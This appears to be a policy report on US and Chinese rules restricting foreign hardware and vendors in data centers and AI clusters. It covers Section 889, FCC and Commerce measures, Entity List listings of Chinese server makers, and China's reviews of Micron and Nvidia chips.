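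A dishonest supplier could leave a part off the list, but lists would help honest manufacturers and let the FCC find every product with a suspect chip. The FCC now relies heavily on luck, as a recent case shows. In July it took action against a drone company, Odyssey Robot, for allegedly claiming that its foreign drones were American. It discovered the alleged deception only because the company had volunteered the name of an American assembler, which then denied building the drones.

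The FCC is also considering how to define who "produced" a device, and two makers of radio modules disagree about the definition. Telit Cinterion wants it to include anyone who signs the firmware or controls the updates. Eagle Electronics, an American company, wants an exception for foreign designs if a US company has sole control over signing and delivering firmware, blocks every other way to update the device and obtains an independent security evaluation. FDD supports a similar exception. Each company presumably hopes to gain customers from its proposal. Both proposals would make control over updates part of the legal test, which the current component rule does not do.

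## Section 889 and other federal purchasing bans

The FCC controls which new models companies may sell but mostly doesn't restrict equipment already in use. The government can also use its power as a customer. Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which became law in August 2018, bars federal agencies from buying certain telecom and surveillance equipment from five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. It also bars agencies from contracting with companies that use this equipment, which gives those companies a reason to remove it even though it is legal to own.

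### Part A and Part B

Part A, in force since August 13, 2019, bars agencies from buying any equipment, system or service that uses covered equipment as a "substantial or essential component" or as "critical technology". Part B, in force since August 13, 2020, bars agencies from signing, extending or renewing a contract with a company that uses covered equipment in either of these ways, even in work unrelated to the government.

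The standard contract clause, *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021), defines a substantial or essential component as any component necessary for the proper function or performance of a system. Price doesn't matter, so a $200 router can count. The clause defines critical technology more narrowly, as items on certain government lists. Most are export-control lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and sensitive electronics, and one covers dangerous pathogens and toxins.

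Section 889 covers all telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Like the Covered List, it covers products from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua only for certain uses, such as guarding government buildings or critical infrastructure. The same rules apply to the five companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, and the secretary of defense can add other companies that he reasonably believes have ties to the Chinese government.

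There are two exceptions. One is for services, such as roaming, that connect to a third party's network. Without this exception, a contractor might break the rule whenever an employee's phone switched to a Huawei-built network abroad. The other is for telecom equipment that can't route users' data or inspect it.

Agencies could also grant waivers for a limited period, and the director of national intelligence still can. The Justice Department has such waivers for cell phones in countries where no other devices work with the local networks, according to *Telecommunications* (2026), a May review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The department forbids agents to connect these phones to its networks and tells agents to avoid discussing sensitive operations when using them.

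### AI companies as federal contractors

An AI developer that sells its models directly to a federal agency is a contractor, so Part B applies to the frontier cluster where it trains its next model, even if no government data ever goes there. Part B also covers the use of a service that depends on covered equipment, so a developer that rents its cluster has to consider the switches in its cloud provider's data centers.

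Part B, however, applies only to the company that holds the contract. The standard clause requires contractors to pass most of its terms on to their subcontractors, but not Part B. A Taiwanese contract manufacturer that builds servers for an American cloud company can use Huawei network equipment in its factory, as long as none of that equipment ends up in what the government buys. An AI developer that serves agencies only through another company's cloud is probably also a subcontractor, in which case Part B doesn't apply to it.

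Like the Covered List, Section 889 covers little of the hardware in a frontier cluster. In practice, it matters mainly for the cluster's network equipment and the building's cameras.

### Hikvision cameras at a leased data center

Suppose a cloud company hosts records for a federal agency. It also leases a hall in another company's data center, where it trains models for private customers and does no federal work. A technician there notices Hikvision cameras above the racks.

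The company first has to find out whether Section 889 covers the cameras, which depends on who made them and what they are used for. The manufacturer is easy to identify here, though it would be harder if another brand had sold Hikvision's hardware under its own name. Whether the use is covered is less clear, because the clause mentions critical infrastructure without defining it. A large data center probably counts, and a company with a federal contract at stake would be unwise to rely on a narrower reading.

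The company must then decide whether it "uses" the landlord's cameras. If they film only the parking lot, it may not. But if the rent pays for guarding the hall, the company is using a security service that can't work properly without the cameras. The exception for equipment that gives no visibility into users' data probably won't help, since it applies to telecom equipment and these cameras record and transmit video.

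If the cameras count as covered equipment, the company has one business day from identifying them to tell the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract. The report must give the contract number, the supplier, the brand and model, a description, and any readily available information about countermeasures. Within another ten business days, the company must describe its further countermeasures, how it tried to prevent the use of such equipment, and what it will do differently. It should also correct any public declaration that it uses no covered equipment.

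The clause sets no date for removing the cameras, but the agency can't renew or extend the contract while the company still uses them, unless a waiver applies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for other agencies, has advised contractors to write a phase-out plan that lists all their banned equipment and to make sure that the replacements comply, according to *U.S. Tells Contractors to Determine through Reasonable Inquiry*, an article by the conservative campaign group Judicial Watch. The company in this example has to either persuade the landlord to replace the cameras or move its servers elsewhere.

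None of this changes the servers. The security benefit depends on what an intruder could have reached from the cameras' network.

### Declarations without an audit

The technician found those cameras by chance, and the law didn't require anybody to look for them. A contractor has to make only a "reasonable inquiry" before declaring that it uses no covered equipment. It must check the information it already has about who made the equipment, but it doesn't need an internal or outside audit. The landlord bought the cameras, so the cloud company's purchasing records wouldn't mention them, and without the technician the company could have made a false declaration in good faith.

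GAO's *Telecommunications* (GAO-26-108630, September 2026) is the most thorough public review of how the Section 889 ban has worked. It reports that federal spending with the five companies fell after the ban took effect in fiscal year 2019, and was zero in three of the fiscal years through 2025. As of March 2026, nearly 90 percent of companies with active government contracts in fiscal year 2025 had publicly declared that they don't use the equipment.

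The spending figure is good evidence that agencies have almost stopped buying from the five companies directly. But it would not include a Hikvision camera that an agency bought from an American reseller. This has been a real weakness. *Multiple Award Schedule Contracts Offered Prohibited Items*, a 2023 report by GSA's inspector general, found that vendors were still offering banned equipment through GSA's own contracts. GSA now has automated processes to remove such items.

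The 90 percent figure is much weaker evidence, because contracting officers at GSA and the Pentagon don't regularly check whether the declarations are true. Their policy is to accept a declaration unless they have a reason to doubt it, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Compliance System That Runs on Trust* (2026), a critical blog post about the full GAO report. The risk of a fraud case probably deters most companies from knowingly lying, but it doesn't prevent false declarations by companies that don't know what equipment they have.

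The evidence is better for the government's own networks, because departments have searched those. In GAO's May review, four of six departments said they had found no covered equipment connected to their networks. The Energy Department found one possible device, and the Pentagon found three, which it blocked from outside access while it arranged to remove them. In 2019 the Pentagon had counted more than 300 connected surveillance devices from one of the five companies. It judged over 40 percent of them high-risk because they were in secure spaces, yet talks in 2021 about what to do with them ended without agreement or action.

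The Pentagon could leave them in place because Section 889 bans purchases but doesn't require agencies to remove what they already own. (*Banned in D.C.*, a report by Corrigan, Fontanez and Kratsios from a Georgetown University research center, describes Section 889 as a ban on use, which is stricter than the law.) The searches also have gaps, because a network scan may not cover an agency's whole network and some manufacturers won't say whose components are inside their products.

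### Seven hundred affiliates

As with the FCC's component rule, there is no authoritative public list of the banned companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, so contractors may not know which names to look for even if they search every building. Virginia Tech's *NDAA Companies* (2025), a list the university's purchasing office keeps for its own buyers, includes Beijing Bangnuo Storage Technology under Hikvision, but a buyer who saw that name on an invoice would have no reason to connect it to the banned camera maker.

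GSA has used commercial tools that trace supply chains to identify about 700 such companies, Bureaucracy Times reports, but it never gave the list to agencies across the government. It shared the information with the Pentagon only occasionally until GAO began asking about it. The Pentagon keeps no such list, saying that companies change their structures too quickly. That is a real difficulty, but an outdated list would still catch more than no list. When the Air Force tested some of these tracing tools, they were only 60 to 70 percent accurate, missing some suppliers and reporting risks that didn't exist.

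GAO recommended that GSA and the Pentagon share what they know with other agencies. Both agreed, though the Pentagon promised only to assess whether collecting the information is feasible. Collecting it would be hard, because the Pentagon relies on more than 200,000 suppliers and has little insight into the vast majority of them, as GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) found. GSA plans to use more customs data, which could help show where goods come from.

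### Changes proposed in June 2026

The two halves of Section 889 have operated under interim rules, one since 2019 and the other since 2020. On June 23, 2026, the council that writes the government's purchasing regulations proposed permanent rules as part of a wider overhaul. Wiley Rein's alert, *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain* (2026), explains the main changes.

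Some proposals would broaden the ban. A company would count as the producer of equipment if it designed or developed the equipment or licensed the intellectual property, so the ban would clearly cover a router that another manufacturer built to Huawei's design. The definition of critical technology would no longer depend on export-control lists and would instead cover any technology a system needs to function adequately.

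Other changes would reduce the burden on contractors. A contractor would not count as using covered equipment just because it sells, maintains or tests it, or because an employee has a covered personal phone. Contractors would have 72 hours to report any covered equipment they discover. Submitting an offer would count as declaring compliance unless the company disclosed a problem, replacing the separate declarations contractors make in the government's contractor database.

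The last change would reduce paperwork but further weaken an already weak check. Agencies now have tools that search the database and show buyers what a contractor has declared. Bureaucracy Times, which still described the change as a plan in October, reported that GSA and Pentagon officials told GAO they worried that staff who buy with government payment cards would lose access to current information.

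### Chips from SMIC, CXMT and YMTC

Section 5949 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023 applies the same approach to chips. Starting December 23, 2027, it bars agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, or from the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The final regulation was due two years before that date, according to Crowell & Moring's *Don't Let the Chips Fall Where They May*, a law firm alert, but regulators missed the deadline. They published a proposal on February 17, 2026, and took comments until April 20 (Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026)).

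The ban covers chips that any of the three companies designed, produced or provided. It therefore applies to an American brand's chip if SMIC manufactured it, though the package may not show this. The regulators acknowledge that the ban could affect nearly all electronic products, from chargers to fighter jets. *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*, another Wiley Rein alert, warns that some manufacturers may have to redesign their products.

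Any banned chips in an AI server would probably be among the many small ones that regulate voltage or store firmware, rather than the accelerators, since TSMC makes Nvidia's. A server maker may buy these small chips through distributors without asking which foundry made them. Contractors struggle to recognize the five named companies' 700 affiliates, and tracing every small chip to its factory will be much harder.

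Contractors were initially unsure whether Section 5949 would also restrict the equipment they use themselves, as Part B of Section 889 does (National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips*). The ban covers what agencies buy, so an AI company could probably keep the banned chips in a cluster that serves only private customers. It is less clear whether the company could use them for a cloud service sold to an agency, because the ban also covers services.

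The rule would help protect against tampering by excluding altered chips that no practical inspection could find. But a memory maker, like other sub-suppliers, would struggle to aim an attack at a particular customer, so the ban may do more to limit the government's dependence on Chinese chips than to stop sabotage.

### Exclusion orders

Section 889 and Section 5949 name companies in advance, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a procedure for excluding any supplier, from any country. An interagency council can recommend excluding a company or its products, and the secretary of defense, the secretary of homeland security or the director of national intelligence can then issue the order (Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025)).

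The first public order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act came on September 15, 2025, nearly seven years after Congress passed the law. In it, the director of national intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software. The order applies to the intelligence agencies and to systems that hold some of the most sensitive classified information. Contractors may not supply Acronis products to the agencies concerned or use the products to perform new or modified contracts with those agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). Contractors whose existing contracts include the relevant clause must check for the products and report what they find.

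Such an order is narrower than Part B because an AI company could keep using Acronis software in work unrelated to those agencies. But it is also stronger because it requires removing the products from the sensitive systems, which Section 889 never required for Huawei routers or Hikvision cameras.

The published order gives no reason. Acronis received an explanation in a separate notice, so outsiders can't tell whether the government found something wrong with the software or objected to the company's ownership or connections. The government could use the same procedure against a server maker or a firmware company, whose customers might learn just as little about what to look for in the machines they already have.

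## Commerce Department import rules and the listing of Chinese server makers

Federal purchasing bans affect only companies that sell to the government, but the Commerce Department can also restrict private deals. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers the information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rules, which control what foreign technology may enter the United States and what Americans may do with it. The bureau also runs the Entity List, which restricts exports to particular foreign organizations.

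The bureau used both tools on June 20, 2024, against Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024), the ICTS ban stopped Kaspersky from selling its software to Americans. The Entity List entries covered two Russian companies and a British one in the same group. They restricted American exports to those companies, but alone would not have stopped Americans from buying the software.

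### What the 2019 order can reach

The Commerce Department's power over imports comes from Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019. The order covers "any acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of hardware, software or services whose main purpose is to process, store or communicate data (Federal Register, 2019). This includes AI servers, their firmware and contracts to maintain them. The FCC's component rule, by comparison, covers only hardware in new models.

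The order bans a deal only if the secretary of commerce, after consulting other agencies, finds two things. The first is that a company involved in designing, making or supplying the product belongs to a foreign adversary, takes orders from one or falls under its jurisdiction. The second is that the deal poses an undue risk of sabotage, an undue risk of catastrophe for critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security. The secretary can also allow a deal on conditions.

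The wording on jurisdiction makes the rule broader than a vendor ban. If a Taiwanese contract manufacturer has a subsidiary in Shenzhen, that subsidiary is subject to Chinese jurisdiction, so Commerce could restrict its servers without showing any Chinese ownership. The FCC declined to go that far when the Hudson Institute's experts suggested it.

### Three years for one antivirus company

Commerce can review one company's deals or write a rule for a whole class of products. Kaspersky was the first company it banned after a review, and the case took almost three years. The Justice Department referred the case to Commerce in August 2021. Commerce sent a subpoena the following May, met with the company twice, consulted other agencies and served a provisional decision in October 2023. Kaspersky objected and proposed safeguards in January 2024.

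The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) gives the reasons. Kaspersky didn't dispute that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. Antivirus software runs at the core of the operating system, where it has access to everything on the machine. The company's engineers in Russia could change the software through updates or withhold updates that a customer needed. Commerce considered how well the software protected customers irrelevant, since Russia could still use it against them.

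Kaspersky offered to change the staffing and operations of its American business. Commerce answered that foreign engineers would keep their technical access no matter who worked in the American office. It also did not accept the company's internal data rules as a safeguard, because the company's leaders could change them at any time.

This argument would apply almost unchanged to the firmware of a management controller. Like the case against Huawei, it is based on what a government could do. But it is stronger than an argument from nationality alone because the access involved is real and continuing.

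The ban let Kaspersky send updates until September 29, 2024, so that customers had time to switch. Anyone who kept the software after that faced no penalty. The order allows Commerce to prohibit use, but its first ban did not prohibit using copies that were already installed.

### Cars, and who counts as Chinese

With a rule for a whole class of products, the Commerce Department doesn't need a separate case against each vendor. It finished its first major rule of this kind in January 2025, for passenger cars that connect to outside networks. Its Bureau of Industry and Security had considered six systems in the car, including battery management, but narrowed the list after manufacturers and others commented, according to its *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). The final rule covers the hardware and software a car uses to communicate, and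 the software of automated driving systems.

The Commerce Department's connected vehicle rule bans Chinese and Russian software starting with model year 2027 and communication hardware from either country starting with model year 2030. Manufacturers with close enough ties to either country may not sell new cars with these systems, even if they build the cars in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025) adds that certain importers and manufacturers must declare their compliance every year, and that companies can apply for permission to make otherwise prohibited sales.

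Two applications in 2026 show that Commerce's connected-vehicle rule can affect a carmaker because of who owns it or where it builds its cars. Polestar, a Swedish brand owned by the Chinese carmaker Geely, has built one of its models in South Carolina, but in June Commerce refused it permission to sell model-year 2027 cars (Brown, 2026, *Polestar Barred from U.S. Market Under Connected Vehicle Rule*). Ford, an American company, also had to ask for permission because it builds the Lincoln Nautilus in China. *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes several carmakers in the same position. A similar rule for AI servers would raise questions about Chinese-owned plants in the West and about Western or Taiwanese plants in China.

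### The data center rule that never appeared

Commerce was expected to regulate data centers soon after cars. Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Rings in New Year with Proposed Rulemaking on Drones* named them among the next targets in January 2025, and that spring Commerce put a rule on its official agenda. The rule's title referred to networking equipment and services in data centers, so it might have covered switches and optical modules but not servers. Commerce planned to issue it as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented.

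Some members of Congress wanted to go further. On October 30, 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) published a letter listing industries in which Commerce should act immediately against Chinese products. The list included AI data centers, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea that same day and agreed on a trade truce. Reuters reported on February 12, 2026, that the administration had since shelved the restriction on Chinese equipment for data centers. It had also paused measures against TP-Link routers, the American business of China's state-owned carriers, and Chinese electric trucks and buses. Two sources said that after the truce managers told the staff responsible for foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia", according to the Reuters text carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

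Elizabeth Cannon, the head of that office, had left by then. In a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators complained that she had reportedly resigned under pressure from senior officials. Commerce told Reuters that it was actively using its powers against foreign technology risks.

Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, explained this sequence to Reuters by saying that China had made clear it would not accept new technology restrictions during the truce and could respond by cutting off rare-earth minerals. The threat was credible because many electronic products contain those minerals. Nothing in the sequence suggests that officials had reassessed Chinese data center equipment and found it safer. David Feith, who had also pressed the FCC for a wider component ban, warned that data centers could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty".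 The phrase is vivid, and he had described the danger mainly in terms of what hidden components might do, but his complaint about timing is fair because operators are now buying equipment that they will run for years.

By mid-June 2026 Commerce had still not published a draft, and it was unclear whether it meant to write one or rely on its general power to review individual deals, according to Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026). Commerce can already use that power. Law360's *Inside New Commerce Tech Restrictions* (2025) reports that permanent procedures for the reviews took effect in February 2025. The Polestar decision shows that Commerce still enforces the car rule. In early December 2026, lawmakers from both parties agreed on a bill to ban vehicles and connected technologies linked to China, with the first prohibitions due in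 January 2027 (Vimal, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*, 2026).

### Why the FCC took over

Commerce had also been preparing ICTS rules for drones and small routers. The FCC instead used its Covered List to restrict drones in December 2025 and routers in March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) describes this as an apparent change of policy. In both cases, a group of agencies convened by the White House made the security finding the FCC needs before it can act.

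The administration hasn't explained the change, but the FCC route has obvious advantages. It is faster, and it let the government restrict foreign-made products in general, whereas an ICTS rule has to identify a foreign adversary, which would usually have meant naming China during a truce. Restricting all foreign products also suits the administration's wish for more American factories.

Acting through the FCC instead of the Commerce Department is faster, but the FCC's tool is weaker in one important way. A Commerce ICTS rule could forbid a distrusted vendor to update a switch's firmware or maintain the switch after the sale, and the public allegations against Huawei mostly concern that kind of access. For frontier clusters, this loss outweighs the gain in speed, at least until the FCC finds a way to deal with updates.

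### Sugon and Inspur

While the import rule stalled, Commerce kept adding companies to the Entity List. In June 2019 it added Sugon, a maker of servers and supercomputers, citing the company's own acknowledgment that its high-performance computers had military uses and users. In March 2023 it added Inspur, one of the world's largest server makers, for acquiring and trying to acquire American products in support of China's military modernization.

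The 2023 listing named the parent company, Inspur Group, but not six of its subsidiaries, including a unit in Taiwan and the company that makes most of the group's servers. Commerce added those six in March 2025 for helping to develop supercomputers for military use. In the same round it added Nettrix, a server maker founded by former Sugon executives.

These reasons all concern what the companies' computers do in China. Commerce didn't accuse any of the companies of hiding something in a server for an American customer. A company that builds machines for the Chinese military may well be easier for Beijing to recruit, so a listing is some evidence that the vendor is a risk, though not evidence that its servers have been tampered with.

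The Entity List doesn't ban imports of a listed company's products. An American data center could buy, import and use an Inspur server unless another rule prohibited it. If the server broke, however, sending it back to Inspur in China would be an export to a listed company and would need a license. Inspur also needs a license for the American accelerators it would have to put in an AI server. Over time, these restrictions make a listed company a poor supplier of advanced machines, though they might not matter to a buyer of ordinary storage servers.

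The list also does not apply to companies in the United States. Aivres, a California server maker partly owned by Inspur, was not among the companies Commerce listed in 2025. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Aivres had sold racks of advanced Nvidia accelerators to an Indonesian telecom company for use by a Chinese customer.

### Half-owned subsidiaries

Inspur's two-year gap was possible because the Entity List traditionally applied only to the companies it named. A legally separate subsidiary could keep buying American technology until Commerce found and listed it. Supporters of a change compared this to whack-a-mole, because a listed company can set up a new subsidiary faster than officials can list the old one.

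At the end of September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the affiliates rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed companies. The Treasury Department already applies a similar test to its financial sanctions. Exporters objected that they would have to investigate the ownership of every customer. China called the rule "extremely egregious" and responded with broad export controls on rare earths, according to Transport Topics' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms*.

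The rule was in force for about six weeks. Under the truce, the bureau suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, and China delayed its new mineral restrictions for the same length of time. Neither side wanted to reopen the dispute when the year ended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension only until January 10, 2027. On November 9, 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that it would also suspend its controls on exports to 16 American organizations for two more months (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)).

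For now, an unlisted subsidiary of Inspur or Sugon can still buy American technology, subject to the rules that apply to its own location and business. Separate controls restrict sales of advanced accelerators to any buyer in China. If the affiliates rule returns in January, it will weaken listed server makers as competitors, but American companies will remain as free to import their servers as they are now.

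### Lenovo's exception

Lenovo, which has its main offices in Beijing and North Carolina, has the strongest position of any Chinese server maker in the American market. It bought IBM's personal computer business in 2005. The following year the State Department ordered 16,000 Lenovo computers and planned to put about 900 of them on a classified network. Frank Wolf, the congressman who oversaw the department's budget, objected, and the department restricted the machines to unclassified work.

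In 2014 Lenovo also agreed to buy IBM's standard server business, for about $2 billion. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American companies, examined the deal for months. American officials were reportedly worried that Chinese spies could reach servers in Pentagon networks remotely or through maintenance. IBM said it would keep servicing the machines for an extended period, and the committee approved the sale that August. The Navy then had to look for replacements for the IBM servers in its warships' missile-defense system.

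The committee doesn't publish its reasoning, so its approval is hard to interpret. It means officials thought they could manage the risk of the deal, but it doesn't cover the firmware in servers Lenovo has designed since.

The Pentagon's inspector general raised concerns about Lenovo in a July 2019 audit of purchases made with government payment cards. He reported that the Army and Air Force had bought almost 1,600 Lenovo products in a year, for about $2.2 million. He cited earlier government warnings about the brand, including one from the Joint Staff in 2016 that Lenovo equipment could bring compromised hardware into the Pentagon's supply chain. But the auditors reviewed the purchasing, not the computers, and the published report contained no technical evidence of tampering.

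The evidence is firmer for a less serious failing by Lenovo. In 2014 and 2015 it sold consumer laptops with an advertising program called Superfish, which intercepted encrypted web traffic in a way that let attackers intercept it too. An American company supplied the program, and the motive was money. The episode is some evidence of how much Lenovo cared about its customers' security, but very little evidence about the Chinese government or about servers.

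Georgia in 2022 and Idaho in 2023 passed laws barring state contracts with companies that the Chinese government owns or operates. It is debatable whether Lenovo is such a company. Its largest shareholder, Legend Holdings, owns roughly a third of it, and the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences owns a little under a third of Legend. To be sure of excluding Lenovo, a state would have to name it or bar companies based on where they are headquartered.

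Section 889 doesn't name Lenovo, and by the end of 2025 neither Commerce nor the Pentagon had put the company on their lists of Chinese companies. The research firm IDC estimated that Lenovo had about 5 percent of the world's server revenue in late 2024, close to Inspur's share. Lenovo sells servers with Nvidia's accelerators and builds many of its American customers' machines in Mexico.

This is hard to reconcile with the legal argument against Huawei, because China's intelligence law applies to Lenovo's Chinese operations as it does to Huawei's. Lenovo's defenders can point to its Hong Kong stock listing, its international management and the absence of any public case like the Australian one. Those are reasonable grounds for trusting it more, but they are judgments about one company's conduct, which is irrelevant to the argument from Chinese law. Washington seems to apply that argument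 mostly to companies it has other reasons to dislike.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Since 2021 the Pentagon has published a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. Congress required it in Section 1260H of that year's defense authorization act. A company can qualify without making weapons if it contributes to China's defense industry through military-civil fusion, a policy under which Beijing encourages civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces.

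The first version of the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies included Inspur and Huawei. The January 2025 version had 134 companies, including the games and messaging company Tencent. Later that year, the Pentagon's deputy secretary told Congress that several more companies belonged on the list, including the optical module maker InnoLight.

At first the list had few direct legal effects, though it embarrassed the companies and scared off some investors and customers. A ban on new Pentagon contracts with listed companies took effect on June 30, 2026. From June 30, 2027, the Pentagon also cannot buy their finished products indirectly, for example from an American reseller. Components are exempt, so this law doesn't stop an American brand from selling the Pentagon a server that contains a listed company's part, although Section 889 or the coming chip ban might.

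A private AI developer can still buy from a listed company, even for a cluster on which it trains a model for the Pentagon, because the law restricts what the Pentagon buys and has no equivalent of Part B. Cautious companies may avoid listed suppliers anyway, since lawmakers tend to reuse existing lists in new bans.

Courts have given the Pentagon wide discretion over which companies to list. The drone maker DJI sued over its listing, and in 2025 a federal judge rejected most of the Pentagon's reasons but kept the company on the list. The judge did so partly because DJI's drones have substantial military uses, which could also be true of almost any powerful server.

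## China's restrictions on US hardware

China restricts American hardware for reasons similar to Washington's, since an American vendor, like a Chinese one, could be required to help its government. It uses security reviews of particular companies, purchasing rules for state bodies, and private instructions from officials, but publishes no equivalent of the Covered List.

### Reviews, approved lists and private orders

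The cybersecurity review is the most formal of these tools. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that any of 13 ministries and agencies can propose reviewing a product that may affect national security, and that a central commission must approve the proposal before the review begins. If the product fails, operators of "critical information infrastructure", mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, can't buy it. Reviewers may consider whether somebody could take control of the product and whether politics or trade disputes could interrupt its supply, so a product can fail even if it has no flaw.

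China also restricts US hardware less openly, through purchasing rules. In December 2023 two ministries told government bodies to choose computers with "safe and reliable" processors. The Financial Times reported that the approved list had 18 processors, including Huawei's, and none from Intel or AMD. State-owned companies received a separate order, Document 79, to replace foreign software by 2027. According to The Wall Street Journal, officials showed it to executives but didn't let them make copies.

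Private companies may get only a verbal instruction. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Such an instruction is hard to challenge, and outsiders usually learn of it only if somebody leaks it.

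### Micron's failed review

On March 31, 2023, the regulator opened a review of Micron, the American memory chip maker. Seven weeks later it announced that Micron's products had "relatively serious" security problems (Bloomberg's 2023 translation) and warned infrastructure operators not to buy them. Global Times' *Micron fails cybersecurity review in China, meaning its products could be banned* quotes a Chinese security researcher who called this the first public announcement that a supplier had failed a review.

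The regulator didn't describe the risks or name the affected products, according to Inquirer's *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases*. Without those details, the finding is almost impossible to assess. An ordinary memory chip is unlikely to be useful for spying, because it only holds data for other chips and has no network connection of its own. Storage drives, which Micron also makes, are a more plausible target because they run their own firmware. In 2015 Kaspersky described malware, widely attributed to the NSA, that could reprogram drives from several makers, including Micron. But that malware shows what an intruder could do to a drive without its maker's help.

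The timing suggests retaliation. The United States had sharply tightened its chip export controls the previous October, and the regulator announced its decision during a summit of the Group of Seven rich democracies. Micron was also a convenient target because Chinese customers could buy memory from South Korean or domestic companies instead.

Micron earned more than 10 percent of its revenue in China. Geopolitechs reports that even companies the ban did not cover became very cautious about dealing with Micron. In June 2023 Micron said that about half of its sales to customers based in China were at risk. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centers in China, where its business had not recovered, but would keep selling to Chinese car and phone makers.

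### The summons over the H20

The H20 is an accelerator that Nvidia designed to comply with US export limits. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip and submit supporting documents.

The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for exported AI chips to have tracking and location features. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature". The regulator didn't name the experts. It may have had in mind a Reuters story from that spring, in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, said that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters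 agreed. Foster also wanted to prevent chips from starting up if they lacked a proper export license.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or let anyone control them remotely. A few days later it published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A kill switch is a built-in way to disable a chip without its owner's consent. Nvidia argued that hackers and hostile states would try to take control of any such switch, which would leave every customer with the same weak point. It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in access for the authorities, which the US government promoted from 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip. Nvidia also rejected the comparison with features that let people find or erase their phones remotely, because the owner controls those features and can choose not to use them.

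This is a good argument against building a kill switch, but it can't prove that Nvidia hasn't built one. It also leaves out firmware updates. Nvidia could already disable a chip that has no kill switch by signing a malicious update, but the customer would have to install it, so this power is much weaker than a command that works at any moment.

The regulator's notice contained no test result, suspicious code or analysis of a chip. The more detailed accusations came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. A translation carried by Futu News compares the alleged tracking function to Intel's Management Engine, a small separate computer inside Intel's chipsets, and cites American proposals for "on-chip governance", meaning controls built into AI chips. Such proposals exist, but they don't show what Nvidia put in the H20. The account's complaints also went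 beyond security. It concluded that customers could choose not to buy a chip that was neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025).

Foreign media also made one attack on Nvidia sound more official than it was. They reported that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, had asked in a commentary how it could trust the company. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that the piece never appeared in the printed paper. One of the newspaper's commentators had posted it on the messaging app WeChat, in a chatty style meant to spread online. The post put pressure on Nvidia without committing the leadership to the accusation.

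### Domestic chips in state-funded data centers

In November 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told new data centers with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The restriction is stricter than Section 889 because it excludes every foreign maker and can require removal of installed chips.

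The dispute then moved to the H200, a more powerful Nvidia accelerator. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing applications to export it to China case by case, and by May it had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. But in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, Quaggin (2026) reported that a US official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that very few of the chips had arrived.

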